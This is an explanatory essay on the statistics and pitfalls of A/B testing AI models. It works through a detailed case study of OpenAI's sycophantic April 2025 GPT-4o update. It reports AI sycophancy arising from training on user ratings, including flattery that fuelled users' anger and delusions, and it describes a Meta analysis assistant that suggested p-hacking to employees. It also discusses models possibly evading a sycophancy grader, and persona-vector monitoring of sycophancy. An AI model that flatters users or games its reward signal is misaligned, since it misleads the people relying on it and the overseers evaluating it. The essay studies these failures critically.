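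Suppose 10,000 users in each group rate one answer each, and 82% of those with the new model rate the answer helpful, against 80% with the old one. The standard error of the difference is about 0.55 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the gain is probably between 0.9 and 3.1 points. With only 1,000 users in each group, the interval would run from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the new model could be worse.

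Before an experiment, a company can work out how many users it needs. By convention, analysts call a result significant if a difference at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the change has no effect. They also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they care about. To meet both conditions, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives a simple rule for the size of each group:

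n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the outcome. The company can estimate the variance from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. Because δ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users.

Suppose 5% of users give the chatbot a thumbs-up, and the company wants to detect a rise to 5.1%. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.0475. The test therefore needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.001² = 760,000 users per group. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily run a test that size, but a small company can't.

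Better statistics can partly make up for scarce ratings. Chen and colleagues had 1,747 rated sessions and about twenty times as many unrated ones. They trained a model to predict ratings from features such as the user's mood and whether the agent had followed instructions. Then they took the average real rating and adjusted it by the difference between the predicted ratings of unrated and rated sessions. If the predictions are consistently too high, the error cancels out in the subtraction. The method narrowed confidence intervals by nearly 40%, about as much as collecting two to three times as many ratings would have. It assumes that the rated sessions are representative of all sessions. Rated and unrated sessions were mostly similar, but users had sent more messages in the rated ones.

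### Rare harms

By the same rule, A/B tests quickly become impractical as failures get rarer. Suppose the old model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and the new one in 2. The difference is 0.00001 and the average variance is about 0.000015, so the company needs about 2.4 million conversations per group. If the rate instead rises from 1 to 2 per billion, the company needs about 24 billion conversations per group.

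If the chatbot held 100 million conversations a day and each group got 1% of them, the company would collect 2.4 million per group in under three days. Collecting 24 billion per group would take about 66 years. Even if the company split all its traffic equally between the two models, it would need well over a year, and by then it would probably have replaced both.

In both cases, the experiment would record about 24 harmful conversations with the old model and 48 with the new one. Detecting a doubling takes about that many cases however rare the harm is. This may be tolerable if the harm is bad advice that someone can correct. But if the harm is a catastrophe, the company would have to let dozens happen before it could tell from the statistics that the new model was worse.

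These figures also assume that somebody recognises every harmful conversation and never raises a false alarm. Suppose an automatic detector catches every harmful conversation but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. The company would then compare about 101 flags per 100,000 conversations with 102, and would need over 160 million conversations per group instead of 2.4 million.

Another difficulty is that conversations with the same user tend to resemble each other. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010) warn in *Online Experiments* that analysts who assign users but treat every page view as independent will underestimate the error and find too many significant results. The same applies to conversations. If each user has 20 conversations and the outcomes of any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction multiplies the required number of conversations by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9,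 which raises it from 2.4 million to about 7 million.

A company that ignores these numbers may treat a non-significant result as evidence that a new model is no more harmful than the old one. With 100,000 conversations per group, it could expect one harmful case from the old model and two from the new one, and it would almost certainly find no significant difference. Microsoft's Copilot team writes that a non-significant result does not establish that two models are equivalent. The team also checks the confidence intervals and delays a release if they are too wide to rule out a decline. Its own staff, trying out the model, noticed that it sometimes inserted code in the wrong place, which the online experiments had not captured.

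### What a sound A/B test can support

An A/B test is well suited to showing whether a new model is better on average for current users. It can establish this without any explanation of how the model works if the experiment avoids the faults that often spoil such tests and the decision metric captures what "better" means.

An A/B test can also support a claim that a known failure occurs no more often than a stated rate, provided the failure is frequent enough and somebody can recognise it. For example, suppose a chatbot is claimed to misstate the maximum safe dose in at most one in 10,000 conversations about medicines. Pharmacists check 240,000 such conversations from the new model's group and find 12 errors, a rate of 0.5 per 10,000 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. The whole interval is below the claimed limit, so the result supports the claim for present use. Pharmacists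 need to do the checking because a user who gets a wrong dose may well give the answer a thumbs-up.

An A/B test gives much less support to the claim that the model will never cause a catastrophe over its lifetime. A model that would cause several a year could still go two weeks without one. Random assignment doesn't help with situations that never come up in either group.

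## How do online experiments give wrong answers?

Microsoft has published unusually candid accounts of how its A/B tests have gone wrong. In one Bing experiment, a bug gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Kohavi and colleagues described the case in 2012 as one of five puzzling results that had each taken weeks or months to explain. Bing's executives tracked its progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the bug looked like a large improvement on their own measures.

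### When the metric rises and the product gets worse

The statistics of the Bing experiment were sound, and the bug did cause the extra queries and revenue. People who got bad results had to search again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements looked better by comparison. Had the bug stayed, many of these people would eventually have switched to another search engine, but the experiment ended long before that.

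To find a better metric, the team split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries is the number of users multiplied by sessions per user and queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The experimenters decide how many users each group gets, so the number of users can't show which version is better. More queries per session often means that people are struggling to find something. More sessions per user means that they are coming back, and Bing made this a key part of its decision metric. Suppose a bug raises queries per session from 2 to 2.2 while people still have 10 sessions a month. Queries rise by 10%, but if people later cut back to 8 sessions, queries end up 12% below where they started.

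Sessions per user is a better metric but harder to use. Running an experiment longer makes most metrics more precise, but it hardly helps with this one, because the differences between heavy and light users grow about as fast as the data accumulate. The company needs more users instead. Sessions per user is also only a stand-in for what the company wants to know, since somebody may return to a chatbot every day because it is useful or because it agrees with everything they say.

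Some metrics do not measure the behaviour they are named after. Bing once added code that ran whenever a user clicked on a search result. It slowed the page slightly, yet recorded clicks went up. A browser reports a click by sending a small request to the company's server, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled this request when the user moved on to the next page. Safari sometimes lost over half of them. The delay gave the requests more time to get through, so Microsoft counted more of the clicks users were already making. Internet Explorer did not cancel the requests, so anyone who already knows the cause can easily look for a sign of this fault by checking whether the rise is confined to the other browsers.

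A ratio can mislead when its denominator changes. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes twelve ways in which Microsoft's teams had misread their metrics. In one case, the team behind the MSN home page moved a block of links higher up, and the block's click rate fell by 40%. The number of clicks had risen by 74%, but the page had displayed the block three times as often. The remedy is to report the numerator and denominator of every ratio separately. Similarly, the share of a chatbot's answers that get a thumbs-up could fall if a better model encouraged people to ask harder questions.

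### Harm that disappears in the average

An average can rise even though a change harms a small group of users. Dmitriev and colleagues report a milder case from Bing, where a new system for placing advertisements increased revenue by 2.3% and appeared to show 0.6% fewer advertisements per page. On the pages people saw straight after typing a query, which matter most, advertisements per page rose by 0.3%, but a large drop on pages people reached with the back button hid this increase.

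The usual remedy is to compare the two versions within each group of users. This only works for groups that somebody has thought of and can identify, and a chatbot company seldom knows which of its users are in a mental health crisis. Estimates for small groups are also less precise, and for a group with 1% of the users, the standard error is ten times as large as for all users.

Experiments can mislead in a subtler way when the new version changes which users belong to the groups being compared. Bing tested a ranking algorithm and found that sessions per user had risen both among people who saw a certain type of extra link and among people who did not, yet there was no significant change among all users together. An invented example with four users shows how this can happen. In the old version, two users who make 10 and 6 visits see the link, and two who make 4 and 2 visits don't, so the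 group averages are 8 and 3. In the new version, everyone makes as many visits as before, but the user with 6 visits no longer sees the link, so the averages rise to 10 and 4. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It can also arise when comparing only the conversations in which a chatbot refused a request, because a new model will refuse different requests.

### Groups that are not comparable

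Randomisation makes two groups alike only if it works and nobody drops out of the data afterwards. A simple check is to count the users in each group. If the company meant to split users equally and the counts differ by more than chance would explain, analysts call this a sample ratio mismatch.

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, check whether the group sizes in a published marketing study fit random assignment. The study compared advertisements with rounded and angular shapes. The rounded ones had 65,495 views and the angular ones 83,331. If views had been split evenly at random, each count would typically be within about 200 of half the total. These were almost 9,000 away, or 46 standard deviations. Google's advertising system picks the people most likely to click on each advertisement, so it had not assigned people at random.

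The mismatch can also arise after users have been randomised correctly. MSN increased the number of pictures in a slide show from 12 to 16, and users seemed to become less engaged. The new version also had fewer users than it should have. MSN excluded automated visitors from its data, using a filter that recognised them partly by how many different actions they took. Some people used the longer slide show so much that the filter classified them as automated and excluded them. After the team adjusted the filter, the experiment showed a large increase in engagement.

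Counting the users in each group can show that something has gone wrong but not what, and groups of the right size can still contain different kinds of users. Suppose a new chatbot drives away 2% of its users, all of them dissatisfied, before the system records a rating, while the old one loses 2% at random because it loads slowly. The numbers will match, but the new chatbot will look better than it is because those dissatisfied users are missing from its ratings.

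### Stopping when the result looks good

Most companies follow their experiments on dashboards that update at least daily, which tempts people to stop as soon as the result is significant. The ordinary p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change has no effect, is valid only if the analyst fixed the sample size in advance. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) report in *Always Valid Inference* that continuous checking can more than double the rate of false positives by the time an experiment has 10,000 observations. If the analyst is willing to wait forever, the rate is 100%, because random variation will eventually produce a significant result.

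Forbidding people to look is impractical, since somebody has to shut down an experiment that is hurting users. Johari and colleagues instead change the p-value so that looking does no damage. They call a p-value always valid if, when the change has no effect,

P(p_T ≤ s) ≤ s

for every threshold s and every stopping time T, including one that depends on the results so far. With a threshold of 5%, the analyst may stop whenever she likes and will still declare a false success at most 5% of the time.

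The method behind it is to calculate, after each observation, how many times more probable the data are if the change has an effect than if it has none, averaged over a range of possible effects. This ratio starts at 1. If the change has no effect, the ratio goes up and down like a gambler's money in a fair game, but its average stays at 1. A gambler who starts with one coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins, because otherwise he could stop at 20 and average more than one coin. So an analyst who reports an effect only if the ratio reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none, however often she looks.

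*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated an experiment with no real effects and checked the results after every 10 people, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while always-valid tests, which allow for repeated checking, kept the false positive rate below 5%. Adobe has built its commercial experimentation service on the same idea, as Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

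However, an always-valid test needs stronger evidence to reach a conclusion at any given sample size. Spotify prefers tests that allow a series of planned looks because they detect more real effects when data arrive in batches, according to *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026). Neither approach helps if the first few days are unusual. A company that stops a test on a Friday, before it has run over a weekend, has no data on weekend behaviour even if the p-value is valid.

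### Many metrics and few good ideas

Every additional metric is another chance of a false positive. If a change does nothing and the company checks eight independent metrics at the 5% level, the probability that at least one looks significant is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of metrics, so each of the eight has to pass at 0.625%. Schultzberg argues that companies often divide by too large a number. If a release requires an improvement in at least one of two success metrics and satisfactory results on all ten guardrails, the threshold should be divided by only two. The guardrails are left out of the count because a change must pass all of them, so adding more cannot make a useless change more likely to be released.

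This is right about useless changes, but a new AI model may be both useful and dangerous. Schultzberg writes that if a change truly improves a success metric, releasing it is correct even when a guardrail has passed by mistake. That is reasonable for a slightly slower music app but not for a helpful chatbot that has become more willing to explain how to make poison. The risk then depends on how the guardrail works. If the company must show that harm has not increased by more than a set margin, a model that exceeds the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the guardrail blocks a release only when the increase in harm is statistically significant, almost any model will pass a small experiment, because small experiments rarely detect such increases.

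Even with a single metric and no peeking, a significant result is less trustworthy than it looks, because most ideas fail. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate the probability that a significant improvement is false:

false positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π))

Here π is the share of ideas that do not work, α is the chance that such an idea shows a significant improvement, and 1 − β is the power, the chance that the experiment detects an idea that does work. With the usual 5% threshold, α is 2.5%, because half of the false alarms look like deteriorations.

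If a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, experiments with 80% power will detect 80 of those 100 on average. Of the 900 ideas that don't work, 2.5%, or 22.5 on average, will also appear to succeed. The company will therefore see about 102 apparent successes, of which 22% are false. If its experiments are too small and have only 20% power, it will detect 20 real improvements alongside the same 22.5 false ones, so more than half of its apparent successes will be false. The table gives the results for success rates that companies have reported. These figures are rough because nobody knows the true rates.

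| Source of the success rate | Ideas that work | False positive risk at 80% power | False positive risk at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Running the experiment again is a good remedy for false positives. In the example with 80% power, about 64 of the real improvements would succeed a second time, but only 0.6 of the false ones, so the false positive risk would fall below 1%. Bing routinely reruns experiments that appear to improve its key metrics. One of them had a p-value of 0.029 on a metric that very few ideas improve, and when Bing repeated it with twice as many users, the improvement disappeared.

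Real effects also tend to look larger than they are. The marketing study about rounded shapes included a properly randomised test with 919 visits, in which rounded corners raised the click rate from 7.2% to 11.2%, a gain of 55%. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each, the gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. With only 919 visits, a difference had to be at least about 3.5 percentage points, or half the original click rate, to be significant. A smaller effect could reach significance only if chance exaggerated it, a problem known as the winner's curse.

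A company that tests many candidate models and keeps the best one faces the same problem. Suppose it runs ten separate A/B tests of models that are all exactly as good as the old one, each with a standard error of 0.55 percentage points. On average, the winner will appear about 0.85 points better. A fresh test of the winner alone removes this bias. Otherwise the company can correct the estimate, though *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues that the right correction depends on the decision. For example, testing changes to a default that years of testing have already improved is different from picking the best of many new ideas, because most changes to such a default will have no effect.

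### Users change, remember and affect each other

People often try a new feature because it is new. Microsoft's Edge browser showed some users a tip inviting them to add a favourite website to their start page, and over four weeks clicks on such sites rose by 2.07%. Analysts found that the whole increase came from the visit on which people saw the tip, not from later visits. The opposite also happens when people need time to get used to a change. Experimenters can look at each day separately, run the test for longer, or include only new users, who have no old habits.

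It is easy to see trends in experimental results where none exist. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph from an A/A test, in which both groups get the same product and the true effect is therefore zero. The estimated effect still starts well below zero and climbs steadily for four days, as if users were starting to like the product. In a three-week experiment on a change that does nothing, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the range expected for the final estimate.

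Earlier experiments can distort later ones. Bing used to sort users into fixed groups and reuse the groups. After one 47-day experiment, its users continued to behave differently for about three weeks. In another, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and they had not fully recovered three months later. Any new experiment on the same groups would have compared users who already behaved differently. Drawing new groups at random for each experiment solves this by spreading the affected users evenly. The earlier experiment can still influence those users, however, and a chatbot that stores past conversations may also retain traces of it.

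All of these methods still assume that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users get. If wᵢ is the version that user i receives, the assumption is

Yᵢ(w₁, …, wₙ) = Yᵢ(wᵢ)

An experiment can give the wrong answer when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Statisticians call this interference, and it violates the stable unit treatment value assumption. Imagine that 100 people are competing for 10 job interviews and all of them write their applications with a chatbot. Half get a new model that writes more persuasive letters, and they win 7 of the interviews, while the other half win 3. The experiment appears to show that the new model raises a person's chances from 6% to 14%, but it only moved interviews from one group to the other. If everybody then gets the new model, there are still 10 interviews for 100 people, so the average chance is 10%, the same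 as when everybody used the old one.

*When Does Interference Matter* (2024) studies how this problem changes the rates of false positives and false negatives on platforms with limited stock, where one customer's booking leaves less for the next. A common remedy is to randomise whole cities or companies, so that people who affect each other get the same version. This leaves far fewer units to compare, which makes the estimate much less precise, and it doesn't work for effects that reach every group, such as the spread of AI-written text across the internet.

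### When the model has learned from the metric

Most of these faults are as old as online experiments. AI models add a new one, because a company can use the same measure to train a model and to judge it. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal in the update it withdrew in April 2025.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 6% of accurate answers and 9% of answers that are flattering but wrong. The old model gives flattering wrong answers 10% of the time, so its overall thumbs-up rate is 6.3%. The company then trains the model to earn more thumbs-up. If the share of flattering wrong answers grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 6.9%. An A/B test will correctly show a higher thumbs-up rate, and testing more users will only make the company more certain of the increase, even though the model now misleads people three times as often.

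In the Bing experiment, the metric and the quality of the product diverged by accident. Training a system on a metric tends to find such gaps, because it favours any change that raises the metric, whether or not the product improves. A company can keep some measures out of training, such as experts' checks of accuracy, and use them to decide whether to release the system, but this helps only with the faults those measures cover. It is also hard to keep a metric entirely independent, because a company that runs hundreds of A/B tests and releases whichever versions score best is also optimising the metric, though more slowly than training would.

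Companies also tend to combine several changes in one release, and changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's dangerous plan in 1 of every 1,000 conversations that involve one. A warmer tone alone raises this to 1.1, as does a better memory for the user's opinions. A warm model that remembers what the user wants to hear might do it 4 times per 1,000, rather than the 1.2 expected from adding the two effects. Testing each change separately would not reveal this.

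To catch such a problem, the company has to test the combination it plans to release and measure the kind of harm involved. To learn which changes interact, it must also compare different combinations, and 20 optional changes allow more than a million of them. Even with two changes, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many users as detecting a single change's average effect of the same size.

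### Replacing the users and the analysts

Language models are also beginning to take over parts of the experiment. Some researchers have proposed using them in place of human participants, which would be faster and spare people from bad versions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, June 2026) works out when this would give the right answer. A company could first collect human and simulated responses to the same changes, learn how the two relate, and use that relationship to predict people's responses from later simulations, so the model would not have to respond exactly as people do.

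The translation is valid under two conditions. Let W be the version, X the user's characteristics, Y the human outcome, Y* the simulated one, and P a label for the human or the artificial sample. Then

surrogacy: Y ⊥ W | X, Y*

comparability: Y ⊥ P | X, Y*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Surrogacy means that once the company knows X and Y*, learning which version a person saw would not improve its prediction of what that person does. Surrogacy fails if the change affects people in a way the simulation misses. Comparability means that the relationship between simulated and human outcomes is the same in the artificial sample as in the human one.

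Persson and colleagues tried this on headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In 417 tests that compared a question with a headline that wasn't one, questions lowered the human click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, predicted a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The two more flexible methods of translation raised the predicted drop to 0.079 and 0.072 points. These estimates are still only about two-thirds of the human effect, although Persson and colleagues write that the methods close the gap because the remaining difference is not statistically significant.

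The main difficulty is that a company can check surrogacy only against changes it has already tried on people. Such a check can show that the assumption is wrong, but it can't prove that the assumption holds for a new change. A stronger model might do better on old headlines, but it would not remove this difficulty. In one of the paper's simulations, the method misestimated a true effect of 0.72 by 0.14 when a new change worked through a mechanism that the artificial responses did not reflect. Persson and colleagues conclude that experiments on language models are "correct only by assumption", while experiments on humans are correct by design. The assumption is also weakest for novel changes, where a substitute for human testing would be most useful.

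*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Meta uses a language model to help staff analyse experiments on real users. The model decides which analyses to run, but ordinary software calculates every number. In one case, discovering that a metric was counting some events twice took ten minutes with the model and would have taken about a day without it.

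The assistant was also sycophantic. In a number of sessions, it recommended ways to make a disappointing result significant, such as leaving out unfavourable days. Some employees asked for this outright, and one asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. In a four-week experiment with no real effect, testing each week separately gives a 19% chance of at least one significant result, and testing overlapping periods raises that chance. Such a search used to take an analyst hours, but now takes seconds. Meta has started to audit completed sessions for this practice, and says launch decisions should be based on metrics, criteria and a duration chosen beforehand. However, an audit can only cover analyses run through the assistant.

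### Which failures call for an explanation?

Analysts can deal with many of these errors without knowing why a product works. They can correct for repeated looks at the data and for multiple metrics, calculate the necessary sample size, count the users in each group and repeat the experiment. These steps are the same for a headline, a drug or a neural network.

Neither a larger experiment nor a repeat would have exposed the Bing bug. The larger one would have measured the 30% gain in revenue more precisely, and the repeat would have found the gain again. Somebody had to know why revenue had gone up to see that the gain was bad news. The same is true of the clicks that Bing had failed to record and of a chatbot that gets high ratings by flattering its users.

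The analysts needed an explanation about users and software, and they found it in behavioural evidence. When MSN replaced the Outlook button on its home page with one that opened a different mail program, clicks on the button rose by 28%. Clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%, which a preference for the new button would not explain. Clicks were also falling day by day. The analysts concluded that people were confused and kept clicking in the hope of reaching their email, so they ended the experiment early.

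This kind of investigation is harder with an AI model. The MSN team knew what it had changed, so it could guess how the change might mislead people. A newly trained model may differ from the old one in billions of weights, and nobody can list and check all the resulting changes in behaviour. Analysts can read samples of conversations, but they have to know what to look for.

Teams also need a reason to look for errors. Microsoft's teams follow Twyman's law, the rule that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. The Bing bug attracted attention because a 30% rise in revenue is hardly ever real, but a bug that raised revenue by 1% would have looked like an ordinary success.

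## What happened when OpenAI followed its A/B tests in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The update looked like a success because users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Three days after the full release, OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted that the model had also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

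OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the events in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The two accounts agree on most points but differ on how clearly staff had warned of the problem.

### What each check showed

OpenAI was used to releasing models because people preferred them, without being able to say precisely what had changed. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that users tended to like a new GPT-4o update, but that describing exactly how its answers differed was still a research problem.

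For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
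|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |
| Expert spot checks | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

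None of the formal checks measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not yet made their work part of its release process. The omission surprised some outside experts because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

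OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to praise users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if this discussion never became a formal objection. But they differ on whether the experts had identified the fault before release, as the newspaper reported, or had only felt a vague unease, as OpenAI described.

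OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good scores, and it chose to release the model. Commenting on OpenAI's explanation, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the company's experts.

### Five days in April

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. In the release notes, it mentioned "subtle changes" that would make the model better at guiding conversations. Complaints started immediately. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

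By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

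Wide release exposed within days a fault that the A/B test had missed, probably because users could now compare the responses they got, rather than because the sample was bigger. Someone in a small test who is told that their idea is brilliant can't know that everyone else is being told the same. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the average user may still have been giving HH a thumbs-up, so a slower rollout judged by the same ratings might have looked fine at every step.

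### Why the update made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI traced the problem to the scores that guide the last stage of training. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

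Simple arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 7, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback has a weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

honest: 8(1 − w) + 5w

flattering: 7(1 − w) + 9w

When feedback has a weight of w = 0.1, the honest answer scores 7.7 and the flattering one 7.2. At w = 0.3, the honest answer scores 7.1 and the flattering one 7.6. So if three changes each shift a tenth of the weight to feedback, a model tested with any one of them will still favour honest answers, but a model with all three will learn to flatter.

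The real changes were more varied, and included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It called its diagnosis an early assessment. The employees who investigated HH similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to the conversations users liked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, the model may also have learned from millions of side-by-side comparisons by users. If so, two of the measures in the A/B test were close to what the model had been trained to maximise.

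This diagnosis is about how the model was trained. It doesn't identify the parts of the network that produced the flattery, and OpenAI didn't need to know which parts those were to restore the old model.

### Was the A/B test wrong?

The A/B test was meant to find out whether users liked HH better, and they did. An experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, helps explain why. They randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was less likely to take their side. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

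A company that looked only at ratings and willingness to return would have released the sycophantic version. Cheng and colleagues detected the harm without looking inside the model, by also asking participants how they judged the conflict. Participants reported their intentions after one conversation, which is weaker evidence than their later behaviour. Still, the study suggests that OpenAI's experiment failed because it didn't measure this kind of harm, and that a better experiment was possible.

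The test also compared HH only with an existing version of GPT-4o, which may itself have been a poor standard. The model that OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI kept GG partly to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

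So GG was the default for a month, and wide deployment did not expose its milder sycophancy soon enough to prevent that. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The newspaper later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot explain harm that continued through the spring and summer.

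Average ratings are a poor way to find such cases. After a later release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, which would be 560,000 people. Even if all of them switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-up rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. With 10,000 users in each group, as in the earlier example of a chatbot test, that is about an eighth of the standard error. And people whose delusions the chatbot encourages may well give it a thumbs-up anyway.

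The expert testers had no more access to HH's internals than the users did. They noticed something because they read whole conversations with an idea of how ChatGPT ought to behave, whereas the A/B test reduced each conversation to a few numbers. This supports the use of behavioural evidence, though one success doesn't show how reliable such impressions are. If the same testers had also objected to many updates that turned out well, OpenAI would have had some reason to discount their unease.

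### Could a look inside the model have given a warning?

OpenAI did not mention examining the model's internals when it described its review process. Three months after the incident, researchers working with Anthropic published a method that might have helped. It produces persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, report that such vectors can be used to monitor and alter a trait.

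To find one, an automated system turns a description of the trait into contrasting responses, some that show it and some that don't. The average difference between the model's activations in the two cases gives a vector v. Researchers can then measure how far the activations h lie in that direction while the model answers new questions. They can also push the model along it:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative value should make the model less sycophantic. Before releasing HH, OpenAI could have given HH and GG the same prompts and checked whether HH's activations lay further in the sycophantic direction.

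Only OpenAI has the models needed to test whether that would have raised an alarm. Research on other models is only partly encouraging. Kelkar and colleagues used vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" to make two open models less likely to side with a user's stated opinion on philosophical questions. But in one of the models, steering it in random directions also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the effect may have come simply from disturbing the network.

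A vector may also capture something broader than its label. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a vector computed from agreement and disagreement. Using it to suppress sycophancy also made the model agree less with correct statements. A monitor built on this vector might therefore flag a model that had only become more willing to agree with users when they were right.

Sycophancy also takes more than one form. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) looks for the places in a network where researchers can best influence one form, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no usable direction for this behaviour in the models it examined. It also cites work that separates sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. HH's users complained mainly about praise, which a detector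 for abandoned answers could miss.

Above all, someone at OpenAI would have had to choose sycophancy as the trait to look for, and that person could more easily have written a behavioural test for it. Either method might have given the worried testers a number to weigh against the A/B results.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert spot checks and to let volunteers try some models before release. In its first statement, it had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

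In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to a different model, o4-mini, within a week because automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI caught this problem after release because it already had a detector for it.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, questioned whether adding the missing tests would be enough and asked what they would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Some evidence came in August 2025 with GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score on offline tests fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main new model. Early A/B tests now measured sycophancy too, which the April tests had not done, and sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

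OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may have learned to avoid flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler forms. Outside evaluations are therefore valuable. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over long conversations. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a further update in October, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards.

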